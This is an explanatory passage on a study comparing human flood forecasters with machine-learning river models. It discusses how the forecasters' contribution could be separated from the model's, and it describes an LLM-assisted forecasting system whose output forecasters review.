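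Tran and colleagues describe the centre's advantage as consistent at all lead times up to 96 hours. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, differs slightly, reporting that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times but quickly lost accuracy. That would make sense, because the river's current level is already a good guide to its level an hour later, so a forecaster has little to add.

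Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise. Forecasters can recognise a model error or allow for a bad rainfall forecast, so this is plausible. But the two sides also used different models, and the comparison between them can't show how much of the centre's lead came from its people. Two sets of invented errors in river level show the difficulty:

| | If the centre's model is good | If the centre's model is poor |
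|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Centre's model without forecasters | 14 cm | 26 cm |
| Centre's model with forecasters | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Centre's lead over machine learning | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Improvement due to forecasters | 2 cm | 14 cm |

The centre leads by 8 cm in both cases, but in the first its forecasters contribute only a quarter of that lead, and in the second the centre would be behind without them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the forecasts that the centre's model would have made without human changes. A correction to the soil water on Monday carries over into Tuesday's run, so the centre would have to keep a second, untouched version of the model running all the time. Researchers in the Fort Worth trial could measure the human contribution to storm forecasts because they had such a version.

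The forecasters may also have had information that the machine-learning models lacked, such as planned releases from dams. If so, some of their lead came from that information, which a service could also give the models.

The study is still a good reason not to replace flood forecasters with the machine-learning models it tested. Those models would probably do worse in practice, because they too would have to rely on forecast rain. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, note that machine-learning river models often lose accuracy when they are given real forecasts instead of reconstructions of past weather. To narrow that gap, they trained their own global model first on such a reconstruction and then on operational weather forecasts.

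Better models could still change the result. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have built hydrological knowledge into a machine-learning model, which they say improves accuracy without manual adjustments (*AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting*). They were still working to make it operational.

The study also had nobody supervising the machine-learning forecasts, so their worse performance doesn't show what would happen if forecasters could correct them when they looked wrong. Nor does it show whether the centre's forecasters need to work on every forecast or could safely leave a river's forecast alone in dry weather.

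*Community HydroAgent (2026)* presents CHA-Flood, a system designed to preserve forecasters' judgement in a form that software can repeat. It uses large language models constrained by explicit hydrological rules. The system compares current rainfall, soil wetness and river conditions with similar past floods to estimate a likely range for the flood's peak and total volume. It then uses that range to choose settings for a conventional river model, much as an experienced forecaster might. Forecasters review the result before any warning goes out.

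In tests on the South Yamhill River, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, and the method improved the simulations of several floods. This is limited evidence, because the tests covered only one river and a wide enough range will contain almost any flood. But because the steps are written down, hydrologists could apply them to every past flood and every member of an ensemble, which would be impractical for a forecaster working by hand.
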